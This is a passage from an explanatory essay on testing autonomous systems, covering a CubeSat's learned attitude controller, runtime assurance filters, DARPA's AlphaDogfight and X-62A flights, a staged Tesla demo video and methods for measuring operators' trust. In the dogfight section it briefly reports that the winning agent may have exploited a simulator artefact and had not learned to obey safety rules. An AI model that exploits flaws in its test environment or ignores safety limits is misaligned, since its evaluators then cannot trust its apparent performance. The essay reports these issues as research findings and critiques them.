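Hobbs and colleagues took a learned attitude controller through most of these steps and into orbit on a 6U CubeSat, a small satellite made of six standard ten-centimetre cubes. The controller had to point a sensor in a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun and using as little control effort as possible. The Sun's position relative to the chosen direction changed as the satellite orbited the Earth, so the controller had to keep adjusting.

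The neural network chose a series of attitudes, or waypoints, and the satellite's ordinary control system drove the wheels to turn the satellite to each one. This limited the errors the network could make, but the network could still choose waypoints that the lower-level system could not follow smoothly.

The team first trained the network on a textbook model of the satellite and searched for conditions that would make it fail. They then tested it on a more detailed model of the flight vehicle in Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator. Next, they put the software on the spacecraft processor and connected it to Basilisk, then added the control board. Before the flight, they ran thousands of simulations with the textbook model, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests.

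The processor tests exposed two faults. The controller was sending commands too often, so the satellite did not have time to settle between manoeuvres. The software also calculated the waypoints incorrectly. The team corrected both faults on the ground. Ten tests are far too few to show that failures are rare, but they can easily reveal a fault that occurs nearly every time. Running the textbook simulation thousands more times would not have revealed a fault if the simulation lacked whatever caused it.

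Hobbs and colleagues do not credit the hardware tests with finding any particular fault. For future missions, they recommend fast, repeated work in simple simulation, processor tests focused on timing and connections, and hardware tests only for risky scenarios or final designs. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but a single project is not enough to establish that hardware tests will usually find fewer faults than processor tests.

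The team skipped physical emulation, mainly because the tests did not involve sensing or perception. That was reasonable for this controller, but the project provides little evidence about whether the same steps would prepare a satellite to approach another spacecraft using a camera.

In orbit, the controller kept the sensor on target while the Sun was far enough away, then turned it aside as the Sun approached. The satellite's attitude usually stayed within five degrees of the simulated attitude, with the largest differences just after big turns, while it was still settling. A five-degree error matters little when the sensor is 90 degrees from the Sun. But if a simulation showed the sensor staying within the 45-degree limit by only two degrees, the same error could take it over the limit.

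The team made the comparison plots after the flight by running the ground tests with the satellite's actual starting conditions, so the close match was not a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues explain that nobody can know those conditions precisely days or weeks ahead, and that tests before a flight are useful mainly for showing trends and the likely range of performance. The plots are good evidence that the simulators represented this satellite's motion accurately, but weaker evidence that the team could have told an operator beforehand what would happen. A stricter check would be to publish a range of expected results before launch and see whether the flight fell within it.

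### A performance monitor that gives early warning

The project also included a statistical model called BetterNet to monitor performance. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of monitor a watchdog. During detailed simulations, the team recorded the activity inside the neural network and whether the satellite met its two requirements: to point within 30 degrees of the target and to stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun. BetterNet learned which patterns of activity tended to go with success. From the network's activity at any moment, it estimates the chance that the satellite will meet both requirements. It also produces an outlier score, which rises when the situation is unlike the simulations used to build the model.

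When the team evaluated BetterNet on data from the flight, its estimate clearly began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The outlier score stayed low, which suggests that the simulations had covered similar situations. In a real mission, six minutes might be long enough to warn a user that the sensor was about to lose its target.

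Despite the warning, the controller was working correctly. It was turning the satellite away from the Sun, as it should, and never broke the 45-degree limit. The two requirements can conflict. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target, every direction within 30 degrees of the target is also within 45 degrees of the Sun, so no controller could satisfy both. An operator who took the falling estimate as a sign of malfunction might have switched off a controller that was making the right choice. A more useful display would show which requirement the satellite was about to miss and why.

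Hobbs and colleagues report this one successful prediction but no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much an operator should rely on the monitor. The monitor also learned from simulations, so it has its own simulation-to-reality gap. The outlier score should help, but only if the difference between simulation and reality changes the network's internal activity.

### Runtime assurance

A performance monitor only gives a warning. A separate mechanism, runtime assurance, watches the system in operation and corrects or replaces unsafe commands. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version in NASA's Curiosity rover, whose software checks the rover's state eight times a second during a drive and stops the rover if a value such as tilt goes outside its limit.

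The mechanism can intervene by switching or by filtering. A switching design hands control to a backup, which might be a simple controller that can finish the mission or a fixed routine that turns the solar panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground. A filtering design changes the command only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

One kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a formula that gives the remaining safety margin. For the satellite, the margin *h* could be the angle between the sensor and the Sun, minus 45 degrees. The filter might then require that the margin never shrink by more than 1% of its current size per second. If *u* is the command that the satellite carries out and *u*\* is the one that the neural network asked for, the filter solves this problem at every step:

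choose the *u* closest to *u*\* such that d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.01*h*

Suppose the network commands a turn towards the Sun at 0.1 degrees per second. When the sensor is 65 degrees from the Sun, the margin is 20 degrees and the limit is 0.2 degrees per second, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 50 degrees, the margin is five degrees, so the filter slows the turn to 0.05 degrees per second. At 45 degrees, it blocks any further movement towards the Sun. The controller keeps working throughout, whereas switching to a backup would interrupt it.

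A filter of this kind needs access to the low-level commands, but the CubeSat's network chose only waypoints. Hobbs and colleagues explain that protection at the waypoint level has to adjust the network's inputs or switch to a backup. These methods tend to intervene more often than necessary and cannot directly enforce limits on speed or turning force. The researchers left the results of the satellite's runtime assurance to a later paper, so the flight is not yet evidence that the mechanism worked.

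The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism can rescue the vehicle, partly because it lets testers approach the limits of the vehicle's performance, recover it when something goes wrong and continue. The mechanism does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can use it with a neural network that nobody can analyse fully. But it adds complexity and uses computing power, and engineers must test it as well. They also have to define what counts as unsafe, which is difficult when the answer depends on many variables.

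Some failures have no such boundary. Runtime assurance could keep the harbour vehicle two metres above the bottom and away from ferries, as long as the vehicle can measure those distances. It could not stop the vehicle from labelling a mine as a rock, because the software has no independent measurement of what the object is. Because of such errors, a navy might send ships into a minefield even if excellent runtime assurance brought its vehicle back undamaged from every dive.

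### Mixing real, simulated and human participants

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated participants. The Department of Defense calls participants live if they are real systems in real places, virtual if they are simulated systems that real people operate, and constructive if they are entirely simulated, including any people. The Department recommends starting with mostly constructive participants and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

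A navy could put one real vehicle in an empty basin of the harbour, seat a ferry captain at a simulator on shore and have a computer generate twenty fishing boats. The vehicle would receive the positions of the simulated vessels and steer around them, while the captain would see the vehicle on the simulator and react to it. Testers could then watch a near miss between the ferry and the vehicle without endangering anyone. This would not test whether the vehicle's sonar can detect a ferry unless someone also supplied realistic artificial echoes.

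Satellite engineers have borrowed the idea from drone testing. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, however, use "virtual" to mean a physical stand-in on the ground, such as an air-bearing table. They describe a test sequence for two satellites that must work close together. Engineers first simulate both satellites, then use ground equipment, then fly one real satellite with a simulated partner. Next, they fly two real satellites 50 kilometres apart but give the software positions that place them one kilometre apart. If one satellite wrongly moves two kilometres towards its partner, the simulated pair may have collided, but the real satellites are still 48 kilometres apart. The satellites approach each other only after this stage.

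The 50-kilometre gap protects the satellites by removing some of the difficulty of close flight. An object that looks large and detailed on camera at one kilometre is at most a speck at 50. The test can therefore check decisions and manoeuvres in real orbital conditions, but the sensors still need testing at close range.

### Stand-in aircraft

Developers can also put the real software in a different vehicle. For aircraft, the Department of Defense suggests starting with a physics model, then moving to a low-cost drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, and finally to the intended aircraft. Developers can also gather flight data for the software with a cheap foam hobby aircraft or an expensive QF-16, which is an F-16 converted to fly without a pilot. If all the vehicles share an interface, developers can move the software between them without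 rewriting it.

Testing on a stand-in aircraft lets engineers separate faults in the software from faults in a new aircraft. If an untested aircraft crashes while running untested software, they may struggle to tell which caused the crash. With a well-understood stand-in that has good instruments, they can concentrate on the software, and they can afford to lose a foam aircraft.

The disadvantage is that results from one vehicle may not hold for another. Suppose the software begins to turn when an obstacle is 300 metres away. A hobby aircraft at 15 metres per second would have 20 seconds to get clear, but a fighter at 250 metres per second would have 1.2 seconds. Tests on the hobby aircraft could show that the software detects the obstacle and chooses a sensible direction, but even a hundred successes would not show that a fighter could turn in time. The Department acknowledges that differences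 between a stand-in and the final vehicle may limit what the results mean.

NASA tested terrain-relative navigation using several vehicles that could each reproduce part of a Mars landing. According to Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, engineers progressed from the old landing images to data from a sounding rocket, a small rocket whose flight imitated a Mars landing. They collected a wide variety of scenes by helicopter to test the software in real time, then demonstrated it in a powered descent on a rocket that could take off and land vertically. In 2021, the system guided NASA's Perseverance rover to within five metres of its target on Mars.

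### Raising freedom and trust together

A system can pass through all these steps without convincing the people who will use it, and people can also become enthusiastic about a system before it has been tested enough. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, working with the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, therefore proposed two separate scales, each from one to nine. Autonomy readiness covers how well the system performs in tests, how realistic the test setting is, how finished the software is and how well the system works with its operators. Trust readiness covers who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and in what conditions. High trust readiness with low autonomy readiness indicates overconfidence, and the reverse indicates underconfidence.

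They illustrate both scales with an invented project in which a satellite learns to dock with another.

| Level | What the satellite's controller has done | Who must find it acceptable and understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Docked a spacecraft modelled as a single point | Its designer |
| 4 | Docked in a detailed simulation that includes contact | A tester, in several conditions, some of which could cause errors |
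| 5 | Run on ground equipment that imitates the spacecraft | An operator, in a simulated setting |
| 7 | Practised in orbit with a simulated partner | An operator, in real operations |
| 8 | Docked with a real partner, in varied conditions | An operator, in several conditions, some known to cause errors |
| 9 | Succeeded on missions in several programmes | The whole community of operators |

At level eight, the satellite plans its actions for each phase of the approach and requests the operators' permission before carrying them out. After docking, the operators separate the satellites and repeat the exercise from another angle or in different light. They extend the satellite's autonomy one phase at a time, after observing it in more conditions.

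NASA used a related approach with AEGIS, software that picks out interesting rocks in a rover's images and takes closer pictures of them. The agency uploaded AEGIS to the Mars rover Opportunity in December 2009, nearly six years after landing, when the rover's main mission was over and the team could accept more risk. At first, AEGIS planned observations without carrying them out. As the team gained confidence, they let it complete more of the steps, and finally let it take pictures. AEGIS has been in routine use on Curiosity since May 2016 and has been part of Perseverance's primary mission.

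Letting a system propose actions without taking them is safe, but as with recorded data, what happens next depends on the operators' choice instead of the system's. This matters little when the system is choosing a rock to photograph, because one picture hardly affects the next, but in docking each thrust changes the rest of the approach. Operators could agree with a hundred separate proposals without learning whether the satellite can recover from its own small errors. Having the satellite ask permission and then act, as at level eight, avoids this problem because it has to deal with the results.

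The two scales are useful mainly for revealing a mismatch between trust and readiness. If operators were delighted with a system after a few simulations, the project would score high on trust and low on readiness, and a manager could respond with more testing instead of giving the system more freedom. But a single trust score can't distinguish conditions where trust is justified, such as sunlight, from those where it isn't, such as shadow. The highest trust level also requires universal acceptance, although operators with good reasons to doubt the system in some conditions might have better-calibrated trust than operators who accept everything.

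Some of the criteria also need revision. Autonomy level five allows playback of recorded mission data instead of a physical stand-in, but this would not count as an adequate test of behaviour under the 2026 framework by Hobbs and colleagues. The description of software maturity at level seven repeats the one at level three, even though level six already requires code that meets flight standards. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues present the scales as a starting point for discussion and ask for reports from people who try them.

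### A rover trial in the Atacama Desert

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues also describe a field test in which the European Space Agency (ESA) prepared for a robotic mission to Mars. The test was apparently SAFER, a five-day trial in Chile's Atacama Desert in October 2013. The rover, Bridget, was an early version of ESA's ExoMars rover. Its operators worked in Harwell, England, and saw the desert only through the rover's instruments.

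According to ESA (2013), the team in Chile worked hard to preserve that isolation. They passed each plan from England to the rover and swept away their footprints and the rover's tracks so that the operators would get no accidental clues about its position. Because Bridget had no working drill, the team dug by hand when the operators ordered an excavation. The terrain and the driving were therefore real, but people stood in for the drill and the distance from Earth to Mars was simulated.

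Contact with a rover on Mars is intermittent, so nobody can steer it continuously. The Engineer's *Move over, rover* explains that ground controllers would give it a location at the start of the day and leave it to find its way. Bridget, the rover in the Atacama trial, could navigate fully autonomously and operate its instruments partly autonomously, according to *Simulating Remote Mars Rover Operations in the Atacama Desert* (2014). The operators produced six plans during the trial, and ESA's *Rover in SAFER Valley* (2013) notes that some covered more than one simulated Martian day. The longer the plan, the longer the operators had to wait before they could correct a mistake.

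As the days passed and the rover's autonomous functions performed as expected, the operators learned to trust them. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues report that the operators moved to high-level tasks, in which the rover worked out more of the details, and used them for increasingly complex operations. It was important that the operators could return to simpler commands if the rover performed worse than they expected. The researchers report no measurement of trust, however, and the operators may have used the high-level tasks more partly because they were getting better at writing plans.

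The desert also produced surprises that a simulation might have left out. Bridget's front wheel flipped a flat rock as the rover drove over it, which gave designers and operators something new to plan for. But the operators seem to have had little trouble with the autonomous functions, so they learned more that week about what the rover could do than about where it would fail. On the 2022 trust scale, the trial would probably count as level six, which requires an operator to accept the system in a relevant environment. Level eight would require the same operators to see the rover in conditions known to cause errors, such as loose sand or deep shadow if those confused its navigation.

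## What do demonstrations add to simulated tests?

A demonstration can show that a system's real parts work together in a real place, and it gives engineers a result to check their simulator against. But it covers only the conditions chosen for that day, while a simulation can cover thousands. The simulation's results are only as good as its models of the system and its surroundings.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

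When the admiral watches the harbour vehicle find six dummy mines out of six, he or she learns that the sonar works in salt water, the software runs on the vehicle's own computer, and the vehicle can find a mine. One success proves that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens. A vehicle that finds 95% of mines would find all six in about 74% of such demonstrations, and one that finds 80% would do so in about 26%, so the admiral could easily be watching either. Repeating the demonstration on the same sand would help to tell them apart, but it would not show how the vehicle copes with debris.

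A simulator can repeat the search ten thousand times with different currents, depths and bottoms. It might show that the vehicle often fails when debris and a strong current occur together, a combination that could take months to arrange in a real harbour. Adding runs makes the simulated success rate more precise but doesn't correct errors in the model. If the programmers modelled debris as smooth blocks and the real harbour is full of chains and tyres, all ten thousand runs contain the same mistake.

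Live demonstrations and simulated tests can each correct the other. A live result can expose an error in the simulator even when the vehicle succeeds, for example if the vehicle recognises a mine only at much closer range than the simulator predicted. The simulator can show how typical the live result was. If the vehicle finds all six mines in 74% of simulated dives over calm sand, but in only 30% of dives across the full range of conditions, the admiral has seen it perform in easier conditions than average.

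The Department of Defense recommends analysing live and simulated results together to find where they differ. It also advises testers to run the system's actual software in the simulator where they can, and to use government-owned simulators so that the evaluation does not depend on the developer's goals.

CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 test flight in a small Cessna with equipment made by Merlin Labs, a startup. The system listened to a mock air traffic controller, answered by radio, turned once the test pilot had said "Authorize", and landed in a slight crosswind. The reporter, who is also a pilot, could see that it flew a real aeroplane, but the controller was part of the test and the test pilot was ready to take over. Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights, and a record of how often pilots intervened in them would be better evidence of reliability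 than another smooth landing.

The other test was a simulation, which Ryan (2026) describes in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. NASA and Wisk Aero, which is developing an autonomous aircraft, had one supervisor on the ground oversee three simulated aircraft flying between two airports near San Francisco. Air traffic controllers handled these aircraft alongside simulated conventional traffic. The researchers could introduce emergencies safely and measure the supervisor's workload, awareness and response times. Ryan gives no results, so the test is not yet evidence that one person can manage three aircraft. The value of even good results would depend on whether the simulated emergencies resembled real ones.

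### The simulated dogfights of 2020

The US military's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme went from simulation to live flight in less than three years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, started the programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in combat. DARPA chose dogfighting, close-range combat between fighter aircraft, as the test problem.

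DARPA first held a contest in simulation, the AlphaDogfight Trials. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran it. Eight teams, including a university institute, small companies and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, wrote software agents to fly a simulated F-16 against one opponent at a time. The laboratory built practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level. A more capable one followed a script and might brake sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, to make it overshoot.

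The best of the practice opponents learned by self-play, fighting earlier versions of itself. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the software saved a copy as another opponent and continued training. The software usually chose opponents of similar skill but kept some variety, because an agent that trains against a single rival may learn tricks that work only on that rival. Because all the versions shared the same simulator, an agent could still learn tricks that worked only there.

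In August 2020 the agents competed in a three-day final that the laboratory streamed to the public. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who flew in virtual reality. According to DARPA (2020), the agent won all five fights. The final had drawn more than 440,000 views on YouTube by the time DeMay and colleagues wrote their account.

The contest showed only that one agent could beat one pilot in one simulator, though DeMay and colleagues conclude that AI agents could surpass human experts. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, was more careful, saying that the AI worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario", according to the defence news site C4ISRNET.

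One limitation was that the agent always had exact information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) notes never happens in real combat. The laboratory designed Banger's display to give him matching information, so neither he nor the agent had to find an enemy using imperfect sensors. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the agents had also not yet learned to obey safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from damaging the jet.

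The programme's manager knew that a win in simulation could be misleading. The Next Web (2020) quotes him as saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", and says the AI may have exploited a digital artefact.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones before full-sized aircraft, but it skipped the drones and went directly to the X-62A, the modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says this saved a year or more. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch off the AI.

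In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the aircraft against simulated enemies with simulated weapons. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. Engineers could use these differences to correct their models and agents. DARPA's announcement does not give the size of the differences, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how far to trust the simulator in conditions that nobody has flown in.

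The aircraft's safety system let engineers fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Defense News reports that they sometimes loaded new software during a flight. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average.

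Changing software quickly is a good way to improve it, but it leaves less evidence about each version. Twenty-one flights of the same program would provide 21 chances to see it fail. If engineers change the program after each flight and also fly several companies' agents, each version may have flown only once or twice. The earlier flights still provide evidence about the aircraft, the safety system and the team's methods, but they are weaker evidence about the agent that flew last, especially if a change that fixed one fault introduced another.

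The X-62A first fought a human-flown F-16 in September 2023. The team started with defensive manoeuvres to build confidence in flight safety and, over two weeks, progressed to nose-to-nose attacks. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

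Officials declined to say how often the AI won. Hefron told Defense News that the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely, and the flights are reasonable evidence of that. The flights don't show whether the agents can beat human pilots in the air, so they don't confirm the 5–0 score from 2020, though readers who remember that score could easily assume that the successful dogfights in 2023 did.

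The flights also still had the contest's main limitation. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A flights did not include real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents or contested environments, in which an enemy tries to interfere. They could therefore show whether an agent could handle a real jet, but not whether it could cope with an enemy it could see only intermittently.

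### How the programme measured pilots' trust

In one role that DARPA envisaged, the pilot would manage the wider battle from the cockpit while the AI flew the dogfight. The pilot would need to check on the AI often enough to catch dangerous mistakes, but not so often that there was little time for anything else. The programme therefore needed to measure pilots' trust in the AI during flight, when they are too busy to complete questionnaires.

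*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes live-flight tests that University of Iowa researchers ran in L-29 jets, old two-seat trainers they had fitted with sensors. Nine pilots took part in nine short combat scenarios, each working on a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that was flying the aircraft. The researchers recorded whether the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked on it, and how hard they were working mentally, then compared these measures with the pilots' own ratings of trust.

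These measures can show how much a pilot relies on an agent, but not whether that reliance is justified. A pilot who rarely looks up from the management task may have good reason to trust the agent, or may be dangerously complacent about a bad one. Highland and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet determined whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. To do so, researchers would need to compare how well the agent performed in each scenario with how closely the pilot watched it.

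DARPA followed the L-29 flights with a simulator event in January 2023 and planned further trust-calibration flights in the X-62A. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*, describes a later project called "Have Fortitude", which brought two L-29s to Edwards Air Force Base in California for thirty days. Its stated aim was to develop trust in autonomy. This differs from calibrating trust, because testers who aim to increase trust have a reason to choose tests that will go well.

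In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study partly funded by ACE, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. Pilots flew real combat manoeuvres, but the agents' control of the aircraft was simulated. With the aid, the pilots performed their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. The increase in trust is a benefit only if the pilots had previously trusted the agents too little.

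### From one AI-flown jet to several

The Air Force wants to use what it learned on collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters. The pilot would then direct several AIs instead of monitoring one. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes flights in which a "battle manager" aboard another jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which worked together against two mock enemy jets. The aircraft were real, but the weapons and mission systems were again simulated.

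Scielzo and Lin studied this job in an F-16 simulator for *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (2025). Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each directed four simulated drones against enemy air defences. A tablet scored how likely each object was to be a real target instead of a decoy, from 0 to 100%, and participants were to treat scores above 80% as recommendations to attack. In three of each participant's four missions, the researchers deliberately made some or all of the scores wrong. Participants could check the readings from individual drones before deciding, and they rated their trust from one to five throughout each mission.

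This design is more informative about reliance than a mission in which everything works, because a participant who follows every recommendation will attack decoys. Participants also learned afterwards whether they had been right about each target, which an operator in a real war might not find out. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the running trust ratings were useful, but their attempt to measure trust from physiological signals had mixed success, partly because the simulator's metal shell made wrist sensors lose data.

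In its next programme, AI Reinforcements, DARPA plans to study some of the conditions that the X-62A flights left out, including several agents fighting together with incomplete information in changing circumstances. The Air Force also expects to use the lessons from ACE in VENOM, another programme of autonomy experiments.

### How a demonstration can mislead

In October 2016 Tesla published a video in which one of its cars appears to drive itself to the company's offices and park. The video opens with a statement that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, later testified about how the company made the video in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said the car followed a route the company had mapped in three dimensions beforehand. Drivers had taken control during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence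 while trying to park itself. He testified that the company wanted to show what it could build rather than the features available to customers.

A demonstration video can mislead viewers about a car's reliability even if every second of the drive is genuine. If a car completes a route on only one attempt in five, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean run. Viewers need to know how many attempts the company made and how it prepared the route. Customers also need to know whether the car on sale has the same system as the car in the video.

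Preparation can make a car look more autonomous than it is, even when nobody is trying to sell it. For *Context-Based Interface Prototyping* (2021), Hoggenmueller, Tran and colleagues filmed an automated vehicle on a university campus to study a display that communicates with pedestrians. The vehicle followed precalculated paths, though it could slow down for obstacles. A licensed operator sat inside to stop it if necessary, but the team removed the steering wheel to make clear that the car was driving itself. These choices were reasonable for a study of the display, but the film would be poor evidence that the vehicle could choose its own route.

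In one study, 42 people each saw an autonomous vehicle in one of three forms: 360-degree film in a virtual-reality headset, a computer-generated version in a headset, or ordinary video. The filmed headset version gave people the strongest sense of being there, but trust in the vehicle did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 14 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference. In interviews, the groups differed in what they had paid attention to, including how real the car's behaviour seemed. Developers who compare reactions to a simulation and a live demonstration should therefore ask people what they noticed as well as how much they trusted the system.

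### Experiments meant to find the unknown

The Department of Defense describes another kind of live test, "experimentation", meant to discover what a system does rather than confirm that it meets a specification. Testers expose an early system to normal, abnormal and hostile conditions, look for unexpected behaviour, and use the results to plan the next experiment. In such an experiment, the Tesla's collision with the fence would have been one of the main findings.

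Experiments also need a different test plan from demonstrations. The Department suggests objectives that begin with "Explore the …", and allows testers to change their criteria as they learn. A harbour demonstration might aim to "find six mines in an hour", whereas an experiment might aim to "explore the effect of a passing ferry on mine recognition". If silt from the ferry hid four of the six mines, the demonstration would fail. The experiment would still succeed, because the navy would have learned about a condition that its simulator may not include.

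Flexible criteria can let a team explain away a bad result by redefining success halfway through, so the team should record each change and the reason for it. The Department also warns that experiments in limited conditions can produce biased data. If the team experiments with ferries only in summer, it may learn little about winter storms. Still, an audience that wants to know where a system fails will usually learn more from an afternoon of such experiments than from a successful rehearsed demonstration.

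### Pairing a demonstration with a simulation

A developer can combine evidence from simulated tests and demonstrations at each stage. The procedure below draws together the Department's advice on checking simulators, its account of experimentation and the lessons of the cases above. It is not an established standard, and the harbour figures are invented.

The vehicle has reached an empty harbour with dummy mines, and the navy must decide whether to let it search a busy one. Before the demonstration, the team writes down what the simulator predicts for the chosen site and for other conditions in which the navy might use the vehicle. Predicting only that the vehicle will find all six mines would be a weak test, since several quite different vehicles could do that. The team therefore also predicts the distance at which the vehicle will first recognise each mine, which is between 26 and 34 metres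 in nine out of ten simulated runs. Someone outside the team chooses where to put the mines, and the team freezes the software so that the demonstration tests the program the predictions were made for.

On the day, the admiral watches the vehicle find all six mines and pass its test. It recognises the three on sand from 32, 30 and 28 metres, but the three on soft mud only from 20, 19 and 18 metres, which is outside the range the simulator predicted. If the simulator were right and the results were independent, three or more of the six distances would fall outside that range less than 2% of the time, so the simulator's predictions have failed.

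Next, the engineers look for a pattern in where the predictions differed from the results. The Department recommends similar checks for the simplified models that engineers use in place of a slow simulation. Here all three errors are on mud, and further measurements show that the mud absorbs more sound than the model assumed. This matters because the vehicle searches in parallel lanes 50 metres apart, so a mine can lie up to 25 metres from its path. The dummy mines on mud happened to be closer to the path than that. If the vehicle can recognise mines on mud only within 19 metres, it will pass close enough to about 76% of them. This lowers the predicted share of mines found there from 90% to about 68% (0.76 × 90%).

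| Bottom | Vehicle, first prediction | Vehicle, corrected prediction | Divers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sand | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Soft mud | 90% | 68% | 75% |
| Debris | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The team then shows the admiral simulated failures alongside the live success. In one, the vehicle reports no mines on mud because the mine lies between two lanes, out of reach from either. In another, it labels a mine among debris as scrap. The team also shows the table, so the admiral can see how common such failures are. Seeing a few vivid failures without their rates could put the admiral off a vehicle that outperforms divers on sand, just as seeing an algorithm make mistakes put people off using it in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

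Finally, the team revises the operating conditions. It keeps the vehicle on sand and leaves debris to the divers. On mud, the team could either use divers or set the lanes 36 metres apart, so that no mine is more than 18 metres from the vehicle's path. The narrower lanes would take about 39% longer to search. They would also require another demonstration, because the engineers corrected the simulator using these six mines and can't test it on the same ones. This time, whoever places the dummy mines should put some on mud, midway between the lanes.

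## Does familiarity bring trust to the right level?

By the time the harbour vehicle reaches a busy port, its operators may have watched it in a simulator, a test basin and an empty harbour. Such experience often raises people's trust in a machine. Researchers know much less about whether trust rises in the conditions where the machine works and falls in those where it doesn't, partly because few experiments have measured both.

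### Measuring trust

Researchers can measure trust in a system by asking people about it, recording signals from their bodies, or watching what they do. Questionnaires are the easiest to use in a military exercise, but Mansfield, Caamaño and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems*, warn that some people cannot judge their own level of trust and others do not want to reveal it. For example, an officer whose navy has just bought an autonomous vehicle may be reluctant to admit doubts about it.

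The timing of trust questionnaires is another problem, because researchers usually hand them out between missions or at the end of a session, when people may no longer feel as they did while making their decisions. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, therefore kept a trust rating from 1 to 5 on the screen throughout each mission, which participants could change with one keystroke. Participants often ignored reminders to update it until a researcher told them to respond.

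The questions may also measure something other than trust. US Army researchers wrote a new questionnaire for soldiers who use armed robots, because the existing ones had little to do with battle. Soldiers could say, for example, whether they would prefer the machine or a "battle buddy". In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. One group concerned following the mission plan, one concerned danger, and one compared the machine with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but the answers ran opposite to what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, perhaps because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

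Even an established questionnaire may distinguish only a few levels of trust. Beltrão and colleagues showed 711 people a short video about police use of facial recognition, and 227 people one about paying by facial recognition. They then compared each person's score on a nine-item questionnaire with the description of trust they chose from a list of seven. Among the 227, people who chose neighbouring descriptions did not always have reliably different scores, so the researchers merged the descriptions into four. The respondents had only watched a video, so their answers show how willing they were to trust the technology before using it, and they may behave differently when they use it.

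Researchers can measure bodily signals without interrupting people's work to ask questions. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe an experiment in which people watched algorithms perform a task while researchers recorded electrical activity in their brains. The brain's response just after each answer differed between reliable and unreliable algorithms, and part of it grew stronger as people's trust ratings rose. But researchers still have to check such signals against people's own reports, as Mansfield and colleagues point out, so this method has some of the same weaknesses as questionnaires. The equipment also needs trained staff, which makes it hard to use on a ship.

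Researchers who watch behaviour don't have to depend on people knowing how much they trust a system, but they do have to know what choices those people had. Before a dive, an operator relies on the vehicle by launching it. During the dive, the operator relies on it by not calling it back, if there is a button to do so, and afterwards by accepting the result instead of ordering another search. Any of these choices may reflect workload, self-confidence or perceived risk instead of trust.

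### Counting right and wrong outputs

A better test of reliance compares the outputs people accept with the outputs that are correct. The over-reliance rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept. The under-reliance rate is the share of its correct outputs that they reject.

Suppose the harbour vehicle labels 100 objects as mines or harmless, and 80 of the labels are right. The operator accepts 76 of the right labels and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so the acceptance rate is 90%. The under-reliance rate is 5% (4 out of 80), but the over-reliance rate is 70% (14 out of 20). A manager who saw only the acceptance rate would not know that the operator misses most of the vehicle's mistakes.

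The effect on the mission depends on what happens to the rejected labels. Suppose a diver checks each of those objects and identifies 80% of them correctly, whether or not the vehicle's label was right. The operator then has 84 correct answers, 76 from accepted labels and eight from the diver's ten checks. This table compares that operator with three others.

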